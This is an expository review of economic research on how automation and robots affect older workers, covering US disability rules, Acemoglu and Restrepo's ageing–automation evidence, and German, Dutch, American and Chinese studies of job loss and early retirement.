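Whether an older worker gains from the machine depends on how likely lifting was to end his or her career. Each of the ten workers has a 60 percent chance of losing the job if output stays the same, the machine needs no operator and the employer chooses whom to cut at random. Even if the machine removes all risk of having to stop because of lifting, it improves the odds of staying only for workers whose risk was above 60 percent. If output rises by half, six jobs remain and the break-even risk falls to 40 percent. A 58-year-old who could have kept lifting until retirement gets an easier job if he or she keeps it, but also faces a new risk of losing it.

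### How American disability rules treat age and physical limits

The rules for Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI), the US benefit for insured workers whose health prevents substantial work, use both physical thresholds and a judgement about how well people adapt. If an impairment prevents someone from doing past work, the Social Security Administration asks whether they could adjust to other work. To decide, it uses the tables in *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404—Medical-Vocational Guidelines*, which combine the heaviest work the person can still do, from sedentary to very heavy, with their age, education and skills.

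The guidelines give the following decisions for people who finished high school long ago and can no longer do their past skilled or semi-skilled work because of their health.

| Heaviest work still possible | Do skills transfer to other work? | Age 49 | Age 52 | Age 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | No | Not disabled | Not disabled | Disabled |
| Sedentary | No | Not disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
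| Light or sedentary | Yes | Not disabled | Not disabled | Not disabled |

A 49-year-old and a 55-year-old with the same bad back, schooling and work history can get opposite decisions on disability claims. The Social Security Administration's reason, given in *Your age as a vocational factor*, is that age increasingly limits a person's ability to adjust to other work. Officials may use the older age category for someone within a few days to a few months of reaching it.

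Transferable skills can outweigh age, but the test for them becomes stricter as workers get older. For people aged 55 or over who can do only sedentary work, and those aged 60 or over who can do light work, skills count as transferable only if the new job requires "very little, if any, vocational adjustment" in tools, processes, setting or industry. New technology that changes the tools of a trade could therefore stop an older worker's skills from counting as transferable.

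A 55-year-old who can keep the same job because a machine does the lifting does not need disability benefits. If the machine replaces the worker instead, losing the job is not enough to qualify for them, because the rules do not treat an unemployed person who can still adjust to other work as disabled.

Lopez Garcia and colleagues' data show no equivalent of the sharp steps at 50 and 55 in the agency's categories. In their data, people's abilities qualify them for about as many jobs at 60 as at 45. But their measure leaves out training, job-specific skills and whether an employer would hire someone of that age. The agency's categories concern the move to unfamiliar work, where older people lose the benefit of experience. Estimates from the truck plant give only weak support for placing the steps at 50 and 55, since they show no clear age penalty beyond 45.

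The guidelines also assume that suitable jobs exist. They list about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, and about 85 percent of these jobs are in machine trades and benchwork, categories that include much of the repetitive manual work that machines can take over. Decisions rely on old government surveys and on the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a catalogue that O*NET has replaced for most other purposes. If automation has removed many of those jobs, the rules overstate how much work a 49-year-old limited to sedentary jobs could find.

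In 2025 the agency planned a rule that would update the list of jobs and remove age as a criterion in most cases, four of its officials told ProPublica. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the plan, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials were also considering an age threshold of 60. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, estimated that the rule could reduce eligibility among new applicants by up to 20 percent overall and up to 30 percent among older workers, in a brief that Portside republished as *Potential Changes to Social Security Disability Insurance*.

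The agency never published the proposal and reportedly backed away from it in November 2025. Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* confirms that the agenda released in July 2026 omits it. On 28 October 2026 the agency revised its instructions to staff on people who cannot do the full range of sedentary work, but Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) describes this as a clarification. The age thresholds of 50, 55 and 60 remain in force.

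## Does an ageing workforce itself bring automation about?

If strength and stamina fade well before retirement, a country with an ageing population may run short of people for manual production work. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) argues that firms respond to this shortage by installing robots, and inventors by designing more of them. If so, ageing is one cause of automation.

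### From scarce workers to robots

In the paper's model, workers aged 21 to 55, called "middle-aged" in the paper, do all the manual production work, and workers aged 56 and over do all the support work, such as services. Leaving aside bought-in inputs, an industry's output is X^α × S^(1−α), where X is the amount of production work, S is the number of older workers and α is the importance of production.

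In an economy with one industry and no machines yet, the ratio of a middle-aged worker's wage to an older worker's is α/(1−α) × S/L, where S is the number of older workers and L is the number of middle-aged workers. If the number of older workers per 100 middle-aged workers rises from 40 to 50, the relative wage of middle-aged workers, who do the production work, rises by a quarter.

Firms use a machine for a task when W/A > P, where W is the production wage, A is a worker's output relative to the machine's, and P is the cost of the machine. Suppose a worker and a machine produce the same amount and the machine costs €22 an hour. A firm that pays €20 an hour keeps the worker, but if a shortage of workers pushes the wage up to €25, the machine is cheaper. Higher wages also make it more profitable to invent machines for tasks that people still do.

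Older workers in this model never compete with robots. Their wages fall as their numbers grow, but automation raises those wages again through the productivity effect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that manual ability declines gradually and that the sharp division at 56 is a simplification. The division has some support in American census data, where the ratio of blue-collar to white-collar and service workers drops steeply from the age of about 50 or 55. But it fits some groups badly, such as older Hispanic men, who ranked near the top for routine manual work in the figures from Cole and colleagues. Productivity at the German truck plant also did not decline with age, so older people may be scarce in production because they have left it, even if those who remain do it well.

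### Evidence from countries, industries and local areas

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries, measuring ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They used population forecasts for the later years because robots last about 12 years and firms buying them have to consider their future workforce. This ratio measures the ageing of the population rather than the workforce, since it also counts people who have retired.

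Countries where the ratio rose by 10 percentage points more than elsewhere added about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers between 1993 and 2014, a period when the average increase was about 3. By this estimate, Germany's faster ageing accounts for about half of the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States.

Ageing alone accounts for about 35 percent of the variation in robot adoption across the 60 countries. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of "close to a half", which may be the 48 percent that ageing and world region account for together. Both figures measure how closely differences in ageing match differences in adoption, not the share of robots that ageing caused. Countries with older populations also tend to be richer, but the link remains after the researchers allow for income, population, schooling and the initial age structure.

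Robot adoption could also affect ageing, for example if young people move to countries where industry is investing. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which are unlikely to have depended on the later spread of robots. The estimated link between ageing and robot adoption hardly changed. Ageing before 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993, as we would expect if firms respond to current and future shortages of workers. Acemoglu told MIT News that the paper provides "a lot of evidence" for a causal relationship.

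A stricter test compares each country with itself in two periods, 1993 to 2005 and 2005 to 2014, which removes the effect of lasting national differences such as a strong engineering tradition. The estimates are broadly similar but less precise. The published table gives identical figures for the ordinary estimates and the estimates that use birth rates, apparently by mistake.

Several other models, described in *Automation and aging* (Aisa, Cabeza and Martin, 2023), explain the link through savings. In these models, people who expect to live longer save more, and their savings pay for more machines. Extra savings should also pay for more computers, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries imported relatively more robots, automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machine tools, and not more computers or manual machine tools. That pattern fits a shortage of production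 workers better than a general abundance of capital.

If a shortage of workers under 56 leads firms to install robots, ageing should have the largest effect in industries that rely most on those workers. In data from 58 countries, a 10-point increase in ageing raised yearly robot installations by 0.25 per thousand workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on workers under 56, and by 0.05 in textiles, which rely on them less. The pattern also holds across industries within the same country, so national enthusiasm for robots cannot explain it.

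However, these figures divide the number of robots by the average size of a country's industries, not by the size of the industry that uses them. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the analysis for 24 countries with employment data for each industry. When they used birth rates to predict ageing and allowed for how many robots each industry already had, an industry's reliance on workers under 56 no longer made a clear difference. Ageing still had a larger effect in industries whose tasks suited robots. The evidence that a shortage of a particular age group leads to robot adoption is therefore weaker than the evidence that ageing does.

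Acemoglu and Restrepo had no local counts of robots for the United States, so they recorded which of 722 commuting zones had robot integrators, firms that install and program industrial robots. On average, 20 percent of zones had one. In a zone that aged by 10 points more between 1990 and 2015, the probability was 6.45 percentage points higher. The size of this estimate depends heavily on using past birth rates to predict ageing, as a direct comparison of zones gives only about 1.5 points. Migration may explain the difference, because young people who move to places with growing industries make those places younger, which hides the effect of ageing.

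### Why older workforces and robots can rise together

According to the same paper, robots in American commuting zones reduced employment and wages mainly among people aged 35 to 54, with mild effects on people over 55. An earlier draft, *Demographics and Robots* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), likewise identified workers aged 36 to 55 as the easiest for robots to replace. A country can therefore grow older and install more robots without the robots replacing its oldest workers.

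Older production workers may still be at risk. Suppose that 10 percent of 45-year-olds and 4 percent of 60-year-olds work on production lines, and that robots replace one in five production workers of each age. Employment then falls by 2 percentage points among the 45-year-olds and by 0.8 points among the 60-year-olds, although production workers face the same risk at both ages. Data from individual plants, such as those Deng and colleagues collected in Germany, allow a more direct comparison. In the model, older workers are also safe only while machines cannot do support work, and Acemoglu and Restrepo note that artificial intelligence extends automation beyond production.

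All this makes a simple correlation between older workforces and robots hard to interpret. Imagine a factory with 70 workers under 56 and 30 older ones. If robots replace 20 of the younger workers, the older share rises from 30 to 37.5 percent, although the number of older workers has not changed. Several different processes can link age and robots:

| What happens | Older share of the workforce | Who loses work |
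|---|---|---|
| Production workers become scarce, so firms buy robots | Rises before the robots arrive | Possibly nobody |
| Robots replace workers under 56 | Rises afterwards | Middle-aged workers |
| Firms with robots stop hiring | Rises afterwards | Young people they would have hired |
| Robots push older workers into retirement | Falls afterwards | Older workers |

Two of these processes may cancel out if they happen together. In a country where older people lose their jobs to robots, there could still be no correlation between the age of the workforce and the use of robots if employers also hire fewer young people.

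A region with many people in their early sixties will have many retirements whether or not its firms automate. If its firms buy robots because they expect to lose those workers, robots and retirements will rise together even if the robots caused none of the retirements. Comparing people of the same age helps, because it removes the effect of having more people near retirement. Researchers also need to know the age structure before the robots arrived, or follow the same workers over time.

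### Do older workers help or hinder new technology?

Aisa and colleagues propose a model in which ageing and automation affect each other through retirement. People live for two periods and choose whether to work in the second. Those who keep working retain a fraction δ of their youthful skill:

δ = (1−p)^γ × θ^σ / G^ψ

Here 1−p is the chance of surviving to old age, θ is the person's skill when young (from 0 to 1), and G is the number of automated tasks in the second period divided by the number in the first. The exponents γ, σ and ψ set how strongly each of these matters.

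If σ is 0.5, ψ is 1 and the survival term is left out, a person with a skill of 0.25 would retain 50 percent of it without further automation, and a person with a skill of 0.81 would retain 90 percent. If the number of automated tasks grows by half, those figures fall to 33 and 60 percent. If people retire when they would retain less than 40 percent, this automation causes the less skilled person to retire, while the more skilled one keeps working. Skilled people who stay at work can contribute to research, which leads to further automation.

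The model is purely theoretical. Its prediction that less skilled people retire first follows from the assumption that they lose a larger share of their skill. Some older workers also fare worse in this model than in Acemoglu and Restrepo's, because it assumes that automation makes older workers' skills obsolete, while in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model older workers do jobs that robots do not do.

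Evidence from Germany suggests that the older workers who help firms adopt technology need not be highly educated. Klemm (2025), in *Early Retirement, Capital Adjustment, and Technology Adoption*, studied a pension reform that took effect in July 2014, only months after the government announced the details. The reform let people with 45 years of contributions retire on a full pension at 63, up to 29 months earlier than before. Most graduates could not qualify because they had started work too late.

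Klemm compared 654 firms by the share of their labour that they stood to lose over two years. In a firm of 50 people, one worker who could leave 12 months early counts as an exposure of 1 percent (12 months out of 50 × 24). Each percentage point of exposure had the following effects:

- The share of the workforce retiring in 2014 rose by 0.33 percentage points, from a usual level of about 1.1 percent.
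- The firm's capital was about 0.8 percent lower by 2016.
- The probability that the firm cancelled a planned innovation in 2014 rose by 1.7 percentage points.
- In surveys in 2018 and 2020, workers were 4.2 percentage points less likely to report new technology at their workplace in the previous two years.

Capital fell in firms with fewer than 60 employees but changed little in larger firms. Klemm attributes the fall to sudden retirements, which left long-serving workers no time to pass on their knowledge of how the existing equipment works and how to fit new machines around it. Investment fell before revenue did, which is evidence against a simple shortage of cash as the cause. Firms with outdated equipment or little training also seemed to cut capital more, as this explanation predicts, but those estimates are imprecise.

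The surprise may matter as much as the workers' age. Klemm cites a study by Stefan Hut of a Dutch reform that unexpectedly raised the retirement age. Firms short of cash also reduced investment there, because they had to keep paying older workers they had planned to replace with cheaper young ones. Klemm's results therefore show the harm of losing experienced workers without warning, but do not establish that keeping them longer would make firms adopt technology faster.

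Klemm's findings are compatible with those of Acemoglu and Restrepo. In their model, too, a loss of older workers reduces automation, because production workers become relatively plentiful and cheap. The effect works through wages across a whole economy in their model, but through knowledge inside a firm in Klemm's account. Klemm also measures capital and new technology in general, so the results do not show whether firms bought fewer robots.

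A shortage of the youngest workers can also slow investment. In 2001 two East German states lengthened the route to university entrance by a year, which left them with almost no graduates from that school track. Lipowski (2024) found in *No Teens, No Tech* that firms that normally trained such graduates cut their investment by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the affected years, compared with similar firms in other East German states. Investment recovered when the shortage ended. Lipowski argues that new technology requires new skills, and that firms spend the least by teaching these to new recruits, who have little output to lose during training.

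This result complicates Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, which treats workers aged 21 to 55 as a single group. A shortage of experienced production workers may encourage firms to buy robots, but a shortage of trainees may lead them to delay adopting other kinds of technology. The length of the shortage probably matters too, since a firm has little reason to redesign its production over one missing year of trainees but may have reason to after decades of low birth rates.

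Angelini (2023), in *Aging Population and Technology Adoption*, finds that the share of information and communication technology in a country's capital first rises with the age of its population and then falls. This pattern could help explain why Acemoglu and Restrepo found no link between ageing and computers, because a rise among countries with younger populations and a fall among those with older ones can cancel out.

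## Who leaves when a firm or plant automates?

Deng and colleagues compared 116 German plants that installed their first robots with plants that never had any. They estimate that adoption raised total employment by about 5 percent in the year the robots arrived and the year after. The number of workers aged 20 to 34 rose by 11 percent and then 13 percent relative to the other plants. The estimate for workers aged 55 to 65 is close to zero, and no age group or type of job shrank.

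However, departures in the year after adoption were also about 12 percent higher than expected from the comparison plants, and most of the increase was among people over 35. A plant can employ as many older workers as before even though many of its previous workers have left.

### The share of work that robots can do hardly varies with age

Deng and colleagues used a 2012 survey that asked German workers how often they did various tasks. They counted three of these tasks as replaceable by robots: making goods, monitoring machines and technical processes, and transporting or storing things. A task counted fully if the worker did it often and half if only sometimes. Replaceable tasks made up the following percentages of all tasks among 2,921 manufacturing workers.

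| | Aged 20–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manual jobs | 29 | 28 | 29 |
| Skilled manual jobs | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Technicians and engineers | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Managers | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| All jobs, including service and office work | 19 | 19 | 19 |

The share of work that robots take over depends heavily on the job but hardly at all on the worker's age. Older workers were not concentrated in the most replaceable jobs. They held 16 percent of the simple manual jobs, which mostly need no vocational training, compared with 18 percent of all manufacturing jobs. Deng and colleagues conclude that the displacement effect of robots is "age neutral", meaning that robots take over the same proportion of a 30-year-old's work as of a 60-year-old's.

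The plants that bought robots were not typical of manufacturing, though, because simple manual jobs made up 34 percent of their employment, compared with 25 percent at the other plants. By the study's figures, about 39 percent of the older workers at adopting plants did simple manual work, compared with 28 percent of those under 35. But applying the survey's percentages to each group's mix of jobs gives a replaceable share of about 22 percent for older workers and 20 percent for those under 35. The gap is small because even simple manual jobs consist mostly of tasks outside the three categories.

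A bigger problem is that those categories are broad. Suppose a young worker feeds parts into a press all day, while an older colleague sets up the press and fixes it when it jams. Both often make goods and monitor machines, so they could get the same score, although a robot could replace the younger worker far more easily. The survey shows that workers of different ages do the same broad kinds of task, but it could miss an age difference in how hard those tasks are to automate.

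The result may also not apply outside Germany. Deng and colleagues point out that young German production workers usually complete a three-year apprenticeship, so they can take on complex tasks from the start. Young Americans learn more of the trade on the job and may spend their first years on simpler, more routine work. If so, robots could displace younger workers more in the United States, which would fit the assumption in *Demographics and Automation* that people under 56 do the production work.

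### Why the model credits new tasks

If robots take the same share of everyone's work, something else has to explain why only the younger groups grew. In the model, an age group's employment after adoption, divided by its employment before, is

(1 − θ + n × ρ) × D

Here θ is the share of existing tasks that robots take over, and n is the quantity of new tasks as a fraction of the existing ones. ρ is the group's share of the new tasks divided by its share of the existing ones. D is the factor by which demand for labour in each remaining task changes once production becomes cheaper. It exceeds 1 if lower prices increase sales enough.

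Suppose θ is 0.19, new tasks amount to 10 percent of the old ones, and D is 1.15. If ρ is 0.5 for older workers, their employment is multiplied by (0.81 + 0.05) × 1.15 = 0.99, a fall of about 1 percent. If ρ is 1.5 for younger workers, their employment is multiplied by (0.81 + 0.15) × 1.15 = 1.10, a rise of about 10 percent. Without any new tasks, employment in both groups would fall by about 7 percent.

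These invented numbers roughly reproduce the German pattern, but nobody observed the new tasks or who did them. Müller and Plümpe (2025), two of the four researchers, explain in *Wie Roboter die betriebliche Beschäftigungsstruktur verändern* that they assume the gain from cheaper production, like θ, is equal at all ages. Only the new tasks can then explain the age gap, so they conclude that the reinstatement effect favours the young.

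The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that nothing else differs by age. Expansion may make a workforce younger, because young people change jobs more often and make up more of the applicants. A plant that won a large order would then hire many young people whether or not it bought a robot. The model's assumption that higher demand raises the employment of every age group by the same proportion rules this out. Deng and colleagues also found no change in how much training plants provided around the time of adoption. If new tasks were the main reason for the age gap, we might expect plants to have trained more people to do them, although they could instead have hired people who already had the skills.

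The results by type of job are more favourable to experienced workers. Among middle-aged workers, the clearest gain was for technicians and engineers, whose numbers rose by about 11 percent. Among older workers, it was for managers, whose numbers were up by about 14 percent one year after adoption. Deng and colleagues suggest that reorganising production around robots requires experienced managers. But managers of all ages made up only 3 percent of employment at these plants, and the number of older managers had already risen by about 8 percent before the plants adopted robots.

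### More than half of the young workers' gain came before the robots

Deng and colleagues measure every change from a starting point three years before adoption. The table gives their estimates of the difference between adopters and the other plants, which are close to percentage changes. (For the 14.0 in the second row, their more exact conversion gives the 13 percent mentioned above.)

| | Aged 20–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55–65 |
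|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, year before adoption | +7.6 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment, year after adoption | +14.0 | +5.9 | +1.1 |
| Hires, year of adoption | +24 | +28 | +14 |
| Departures, year after adoption | +4 | +20 | +16 |

The adopters had already gained young workers before they had any robots. Part of this early gap arose because the number of young workers at the plants without robots fell by about 2 percent. The adopters may also have hired early to prepare for the new machines, or they may recruit differently from other firms for reasons that predate the robots. Dutch evidence makes this last explanation plausible, although it does not concern age. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) found in *Robots and Workers* that robot-adopting firms hire people with higher earning potential even before they adopt, and that such differences between workers account for about half of the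 apparent effects of robots on pay and employment.

If we count only from the year before adoption, employment rose by about 6 percent among the young and 5 percent among the middle-aged, and fell by 1 percent among older workers. The main contrast is then between people over 55 and everyone else, since the young gained only slightly more than the middle-aged.

Deng and colleagues attribute the growing share of young workers to more hiring of young people, and report that the young made up a larger share of new recruits at adopting plants. But hires of people aged 35 to 54 rose by at least as much in the year of adoption. The two groups differ more clearly in departures, which rose by about a fifth among the middle-aged and barely at all among the young.

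The estimates are also imprecise because the study includes only 116 adopters. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the number of older workers runs from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. The increase in older workers' departures is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level. The study follows plants for only one year after adoption and includes only those that survived to answer a survey in 2019, so it would miss slower effects and any plant that automated and then closed before the survey.

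### How a stable head count can hide departures

The number of older workers at a plant changes in three ways:

older workers at the end = older workers at the start + staff who turn 55 + older recruits − older leavers

A plant can lose more older workers after it automates and still employ as many of them as before. For example, a plant might have 200 workers, 40 of them 55 or older. In an ordinary year, four of the older workers leave, four other workers turn 55, and the plant hires four people in their twenties. In a year after the robots arrive, each of those numbers is seven. The plant ends both years with 200 workers, 40 of them 55 or older.

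Workers moving into older age groups had a large effect on the German data. At plants without robots, the number of workers aged 55 to 65 grew by more than a fifth in four years, while the numbers of young and middle-aged workers fell. The number of older workers grew about as fast at plants that adopted robots, so an estimate of zero for this group means that robots made no visible difference to a rapid increase. The comparison removes the effect of ageing only if both kinds of plant had similar proportions of workers in their early fifties.

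The head counts are also too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect as small as the departure figures suggest. The average adopter had 223 workers, about 45 of them over 55, and lost four or five of these older workers in a typical year, so a 16 percent rise means less than one extra departure a year. The margin of error on the number of older workers is about 8 percent, or three to four people. The departure records also don't distinguish workers whom the plant pushed out from those who retired as planned.

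New technology can hurt older workers without making them leave. In *New technologies, organisation and age*, Aubert, Caroli and Roger (2006) found that older workers received a smaller share of total pay at French firms that used new technologies and new ways of organising work, while younger workers received a larger share. The pattern also held within occupational groups, so it does not arise simply because innovative firms employ more engineers and fewer labourers. New technology affected older workers mainly by reducing their chances of being hired, while reorganisation affected them through departures. After a reorganisation, people became less likely to leave, but the drop was much smaller for older workers than for the young.

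A fall in the hiring of older people does not harm a 58-year-old who keeps the same job, but it makes that job harder to replace. It can also reduce the older share of a firm's workforce without any dismissals. German research by Battisti, Dustmann and Schönberg (2023), which Deng and colleagues cite, found that the share of older workers fell and staff turnover rose after plants changed their technology or organisation. From the falling share alone, one could not tell whether older people had left or younger ones had joined.

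### Dutch workers after their employer automates

Bessen and colleagues avoid this problem by following individual people, including those who leave. They measure automation by what Dutch firms pay outside specialists for automation services, which is a separate item in company accounts. This spending covers warehouse systems, self-service checkouts and automated customer service as well as robots. A firm counts as automating in a year when this spending, as a share of its costs, is at least three times the firm's usual level. Of the 35,567 firms in the data for 2000 to 2016, 29 percent had at least one such year.

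The main analysis in the 2020 draft covers about 100,000 people who had worked for their employer for at least three years when it automated. The comparison group is about 900,000 people at firms that automated at least five years later, matched by industry, year and past earnings.

Firms that automate at some point differ from those that never do, so it is important to compare early automators with later ones. In the Dutch data, employment grew about 2 percent a year faster at firms that automated than at those that never did. When Bessen and colleagues looked only at automating firms, employment growth slowed after automation and then turned negative. This casts some doubt on the 5 percent rise at German plants, because Deng and colleagues compared adopters with plants that never had robots. They found no clear difference in total employment growth before adoption, but they had so few adopters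 that they could have missed a small one.

Workers at automating Dutch firms lost 9 percent of a year's pay over five years, according to the 2025 published version of a study by Bessen and colleagues. In the 2020 draft, the loss was 10 percent, or about €4,000. The yearly loss in that draft grew from about 1 percent of a year's pay in the year their firm automated to 3 percent in the fifth year. By then, 12.5 percent were leaving their employer each year, compared with 8.8 percent in the comparison group. A study that stopped after one year, as the German one did, would have missed most of the loss.

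The lost earnings came from time out of work, about 13 extra days per person over the five years. Daily pay did not clearly change for those who had a job, and benefits replaced only about 15 percent of the loss. Pay may be less secure elsewhere, since Müller and Plümpe cite German research in which automation reduced the wages of older workers and of those who were easiest to replace. Unlike automation, large purchases of computers did not reduce Dutch workers' earnings.

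The published study concludes that losses were larger for older and middle-educated workers, and at smaller firms. In the draft, workers aged 50 and over lost about 3.1 percent of a year's pay in each of the five years, compared with 1.3 percent for those in their forties and 1.9 percent for those in their thirties. The five-year total was about 15 percent of a year's pay for the oldest group and 7 percent for those in their forties. The draft's evidence that older workers lost pay is stronger than its evidence that they lost more than everyone else, because the gap between these two groups is significant only at the 10 percent level and the estimate for workers under 30 is too imprecise to be useful.

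In the draft, older workers were no more likely than younger ones to leave an automating firm, but they lost more because they spent longer without work afterwards. In the expected-loss formula, E × S × C, automation raised the chance of leaving (S) by a similar amount at different ages, but the loss from leaving (C) was larger for older workers. The French finding on hiring may help explain their longer time without work, since older workers who leave need another firm to hire them.

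The German figures seem to conflict with this, because departures there rose mainly among people over 35. But those figures include everyone at the plant, while the main Dutch results leave out anyone with less than three years' service. Bessen and colleagues analysed those recent recruits separately and found no loss of earnings and no significant rise in departures. Many young workers are recent recruits, so the age pattern in Germany may partly reflect length of service.

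Newcomers may have fared better because they had less knowledge tied to the old way of working, or because the firm had hired them with the new technology in mind. American data support the first explanation. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied technologies that raise demand for the workers they affect instead of replacing them. Employment in the affected groups and the pay of new entrants rose, but the earnings of people already in those jobs fell, mainly among older, white-collar and higher-paid workers.

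Some of the older Dutch workers' lost earnings reflect retirement. In the draft, Bessen and colleagues found that five years after automation, workers at automating firms were 0.3 percentage points more likely to be drawing a pension before the statutory age, compared with a base of 1.7 percent. That average includes people in their thirties, who could not have retired, and the oldest workers account for the entire effect. If one worker in ten was old enough to take an early pension, the increase among those workers would be about 3 percentage points. An early retiree's wages fall to zero, so all of that pay counts as a loss in the study, even if the worker was glad to retire.

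## Does automation push older workers into early retirement?

Older Dutch workers became slightly more likely to draw an early pension after their employer automated. Studies that compare whole regions or countries also count people who lose work outside the automating firms, and they mostly find that older workers stop working earlier where exposure to automation is higher. How many stop seems to depend heavily on whether they can live on a benefit or pension.

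### Where Americans go when robots arrive

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each additional robot in an American commuting zone lowers employment there by about six workers. Some of the lost jobs are in shops, construction or personal services, which lose customers when local people earn less. Nationally, the estimated fall is smaller, at 3.3 workers per robot, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. In their work on ageing, the same economists reported that the losses fall mainly on people aged 35 to 54, with only mild effects on people over 55.

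*Robots and Non-participation in the US* (Lerch, 2020) covers white men of working age from the early 1990s to 2014, because their participation in the labour force had fallen the most. For every ten workers displaced by robots, six left the labour force, meaning they neither had a job nor looked for one. Lerch found no sign that people moved to areas with fewer robots, and in most cases no relative took a job to make up for the lost income.

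About half of those who left the labour force were men over 55 who retired early. Another three in ten were aged 35 to 54, and more than half of these went onto disability insurance or began to draw a pension. Only one in ten was under 35, and most of these returned to education. *Automation and SSDI Applications* reports conflicting evidence on disability, with fewer applications where exposure was higher.

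The timing of retirement followed the pension rules. Less educated men began to retire in their fifties, when the United States waives most penalties for people without a job who withdraw early from pension plans. College graduates began to retire at 62, when they could claim Social Security.

Middle-aged workers can account for most job losses even when most of the people who stop working for good are older. Suppose robots displace 60 workers aged 35 to 54 and 30 workers over 55. If 30 percent of the first group and all of the second give up looking for work, 18 middle-aged and 30 older people leave the labour force. This may partly explain why Lerch's results differ from those of Acemoglu and Restrepo, who measured employment and included women and other racial groups.

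Because Lerch compared areas, the men who retired early may not have been the ones robots replaced. The number of people affected is also uncertain. The paper on white men estimates that each robot drove two workers out of the labour force, while *Robots and Non-Participation*, a 2026 policy brief by Di Giacomo and Lerch, puts the figure at four. The brief also reports that younger people improved their skills while older workers left the labour force permanently.

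### Germany kept its factory workers, but some retired early

Robots seem to have done less harm in Germany. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that robots caused existing manufacturing workers to lose jobs or earnings, and many of these workers moved into better-paid occupations. Manufacturing employment still fell because fewer young people entered the industry, but new jobs in local services made up for the loss. Albinowski and Lewandowski (2022) cite this research in *The impact of ICT and robots on labour market outcomes* as evidence that robots worsened the prospects of younger workers.

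This seems to contradict the data from Deng and colleagues, in which plants that installed their first robots gained young workers, but both findings could be true. According to Di Giacomo and Lerch, the job losses in Europe occur at firms that do not adopt robots and become less competitive. Plants with robots could therefore take on more young people while the region as a whole has fewer factory jobs for them.

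In *Training or Retiring?*, Bertermann, Dauth and two colleagues (2025) found that older workers had not entirely escaped the effects of automation. They compared 402 German counties, using the records of people who had jobs in 1996 and were born between 1949 and 1964. They counted people as retired early if they permanently left the employment records after turning 50 and before the official pension age, without having died or emigrated.

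By this measure, about 16.4 percent of manufacturing workers retired early. The share was 0.4 percentage points higher in a county at the upper quartile of robot exposure than in one at the lower quartile, and the average age of leaving was about three weeks lower. So few extra departures would barely affect an average for all existing workers, which may be why the earlier research found no job losses.

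The German estimate is less certain than its small margin of error suggests. The robot data are broken down into only 20 industries, and counties with similar industries tend to have similar outcomes for reasons unrelated to robots. When Bertermann and colleagues allowed for this, some of their robot results were no longer statistically significant. They also counted a few people who became self-employed as retired. Still, the estimate is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that departures of older workers rose at the plants they studied.

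### Older Chinese workers lost jobs, but few formally retired

Most of China's robots arrived after 2010, so researchers could follow people through a much faster change. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) tracked 7,098 employees outside farming, aged 16 to 59 in 2010, until 2016. They measured each city's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 2000, and used robot adoption in nine European countries as an instrument for that exposure. They compared the same person over time as exposure rose.

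A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the chance of having a job by 5.4 percentage points, or about 7 percent. Among people who stayed in work, hourly earnings fell by 8 percent while monthly hours rose by 8 percent, so annual earnings did not clearly change. The employment result is more reliable than the pay result, because people reported their own hours and the earnings data end in 2014.

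The table gives the effects of the same increase by age.

| | Aged 16–24 | Aged 25–44 | Aged 45–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job (percentage points) | −3.7 | −4.1 | −6.9 |
| Hourly earnings | No clear change | −8.9% | −6.6% |
| Chance of technical training in the past year (percentage points) | +4.2 | +1.4 | No clear change |

The oldest group lost the most jobs, unlike in the United States, and did not train more. Early retirement explains little of their job loss. Of the 6.9 percentage points, 2.6 were people who left the labour force, so the other 4.3 were unemployed and looking for work. Early retirement rose by only 0.4 points, from a base of 1.0 percent.

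That figure probably misses some early exits. Giuntella and colleagues counted women as retiring early only if they stopped working before 50, although the pension age for some female employees was 55. Every woman in the oldest group had turned 50 by the end of the study. But even if all those who left the labour force had retired, they would make up less than half of the older people who lost work.

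Electronics contributes more than any other industry to the Chinese estimates, much as car making does to the American ones. Giuntella and colleagues find similar results when they leave out either electronics or vehicles, so a slump or boom in a single industry is unlikely to explain them.

### Computers hurt older women more than robots hurt older men

In recent European data, robots affected older workers less than investment in information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers, software and databases. Albinowski and Lewandowski compared industries in 14 countries between 2010 and 2018. They estimated how robots and ICT investment each changed the shares of men and women of different ages in an industry's employment and total pay.

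Robots reduced the employment shares of men aged 20 to 49, especially in routine manual jobs, but not those of men aged 50 or over. ICT reduced the shares of men aged 30 to 59 and women aged 60 or over, but raised those of women under 50. Many of the older women affected were in office and other cognitive jobs, where their computer skills were relatively weak. Growth in ICT had a much larger effect than growth in robots over these years. Researchers who look only at robots could therefore conclude that technology does not harm older workers, although ICT has harmed older women in office jobs.

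Albinowski and Lewandowski suggest that seniority protects older men from robots. Their results are still consistent with some of these men retiring early, because older men's share of employment can hold steady if the industry also employs fewer younger people. This could explain why older men appear protected in the European data even though there were extra early retirements in Germany.

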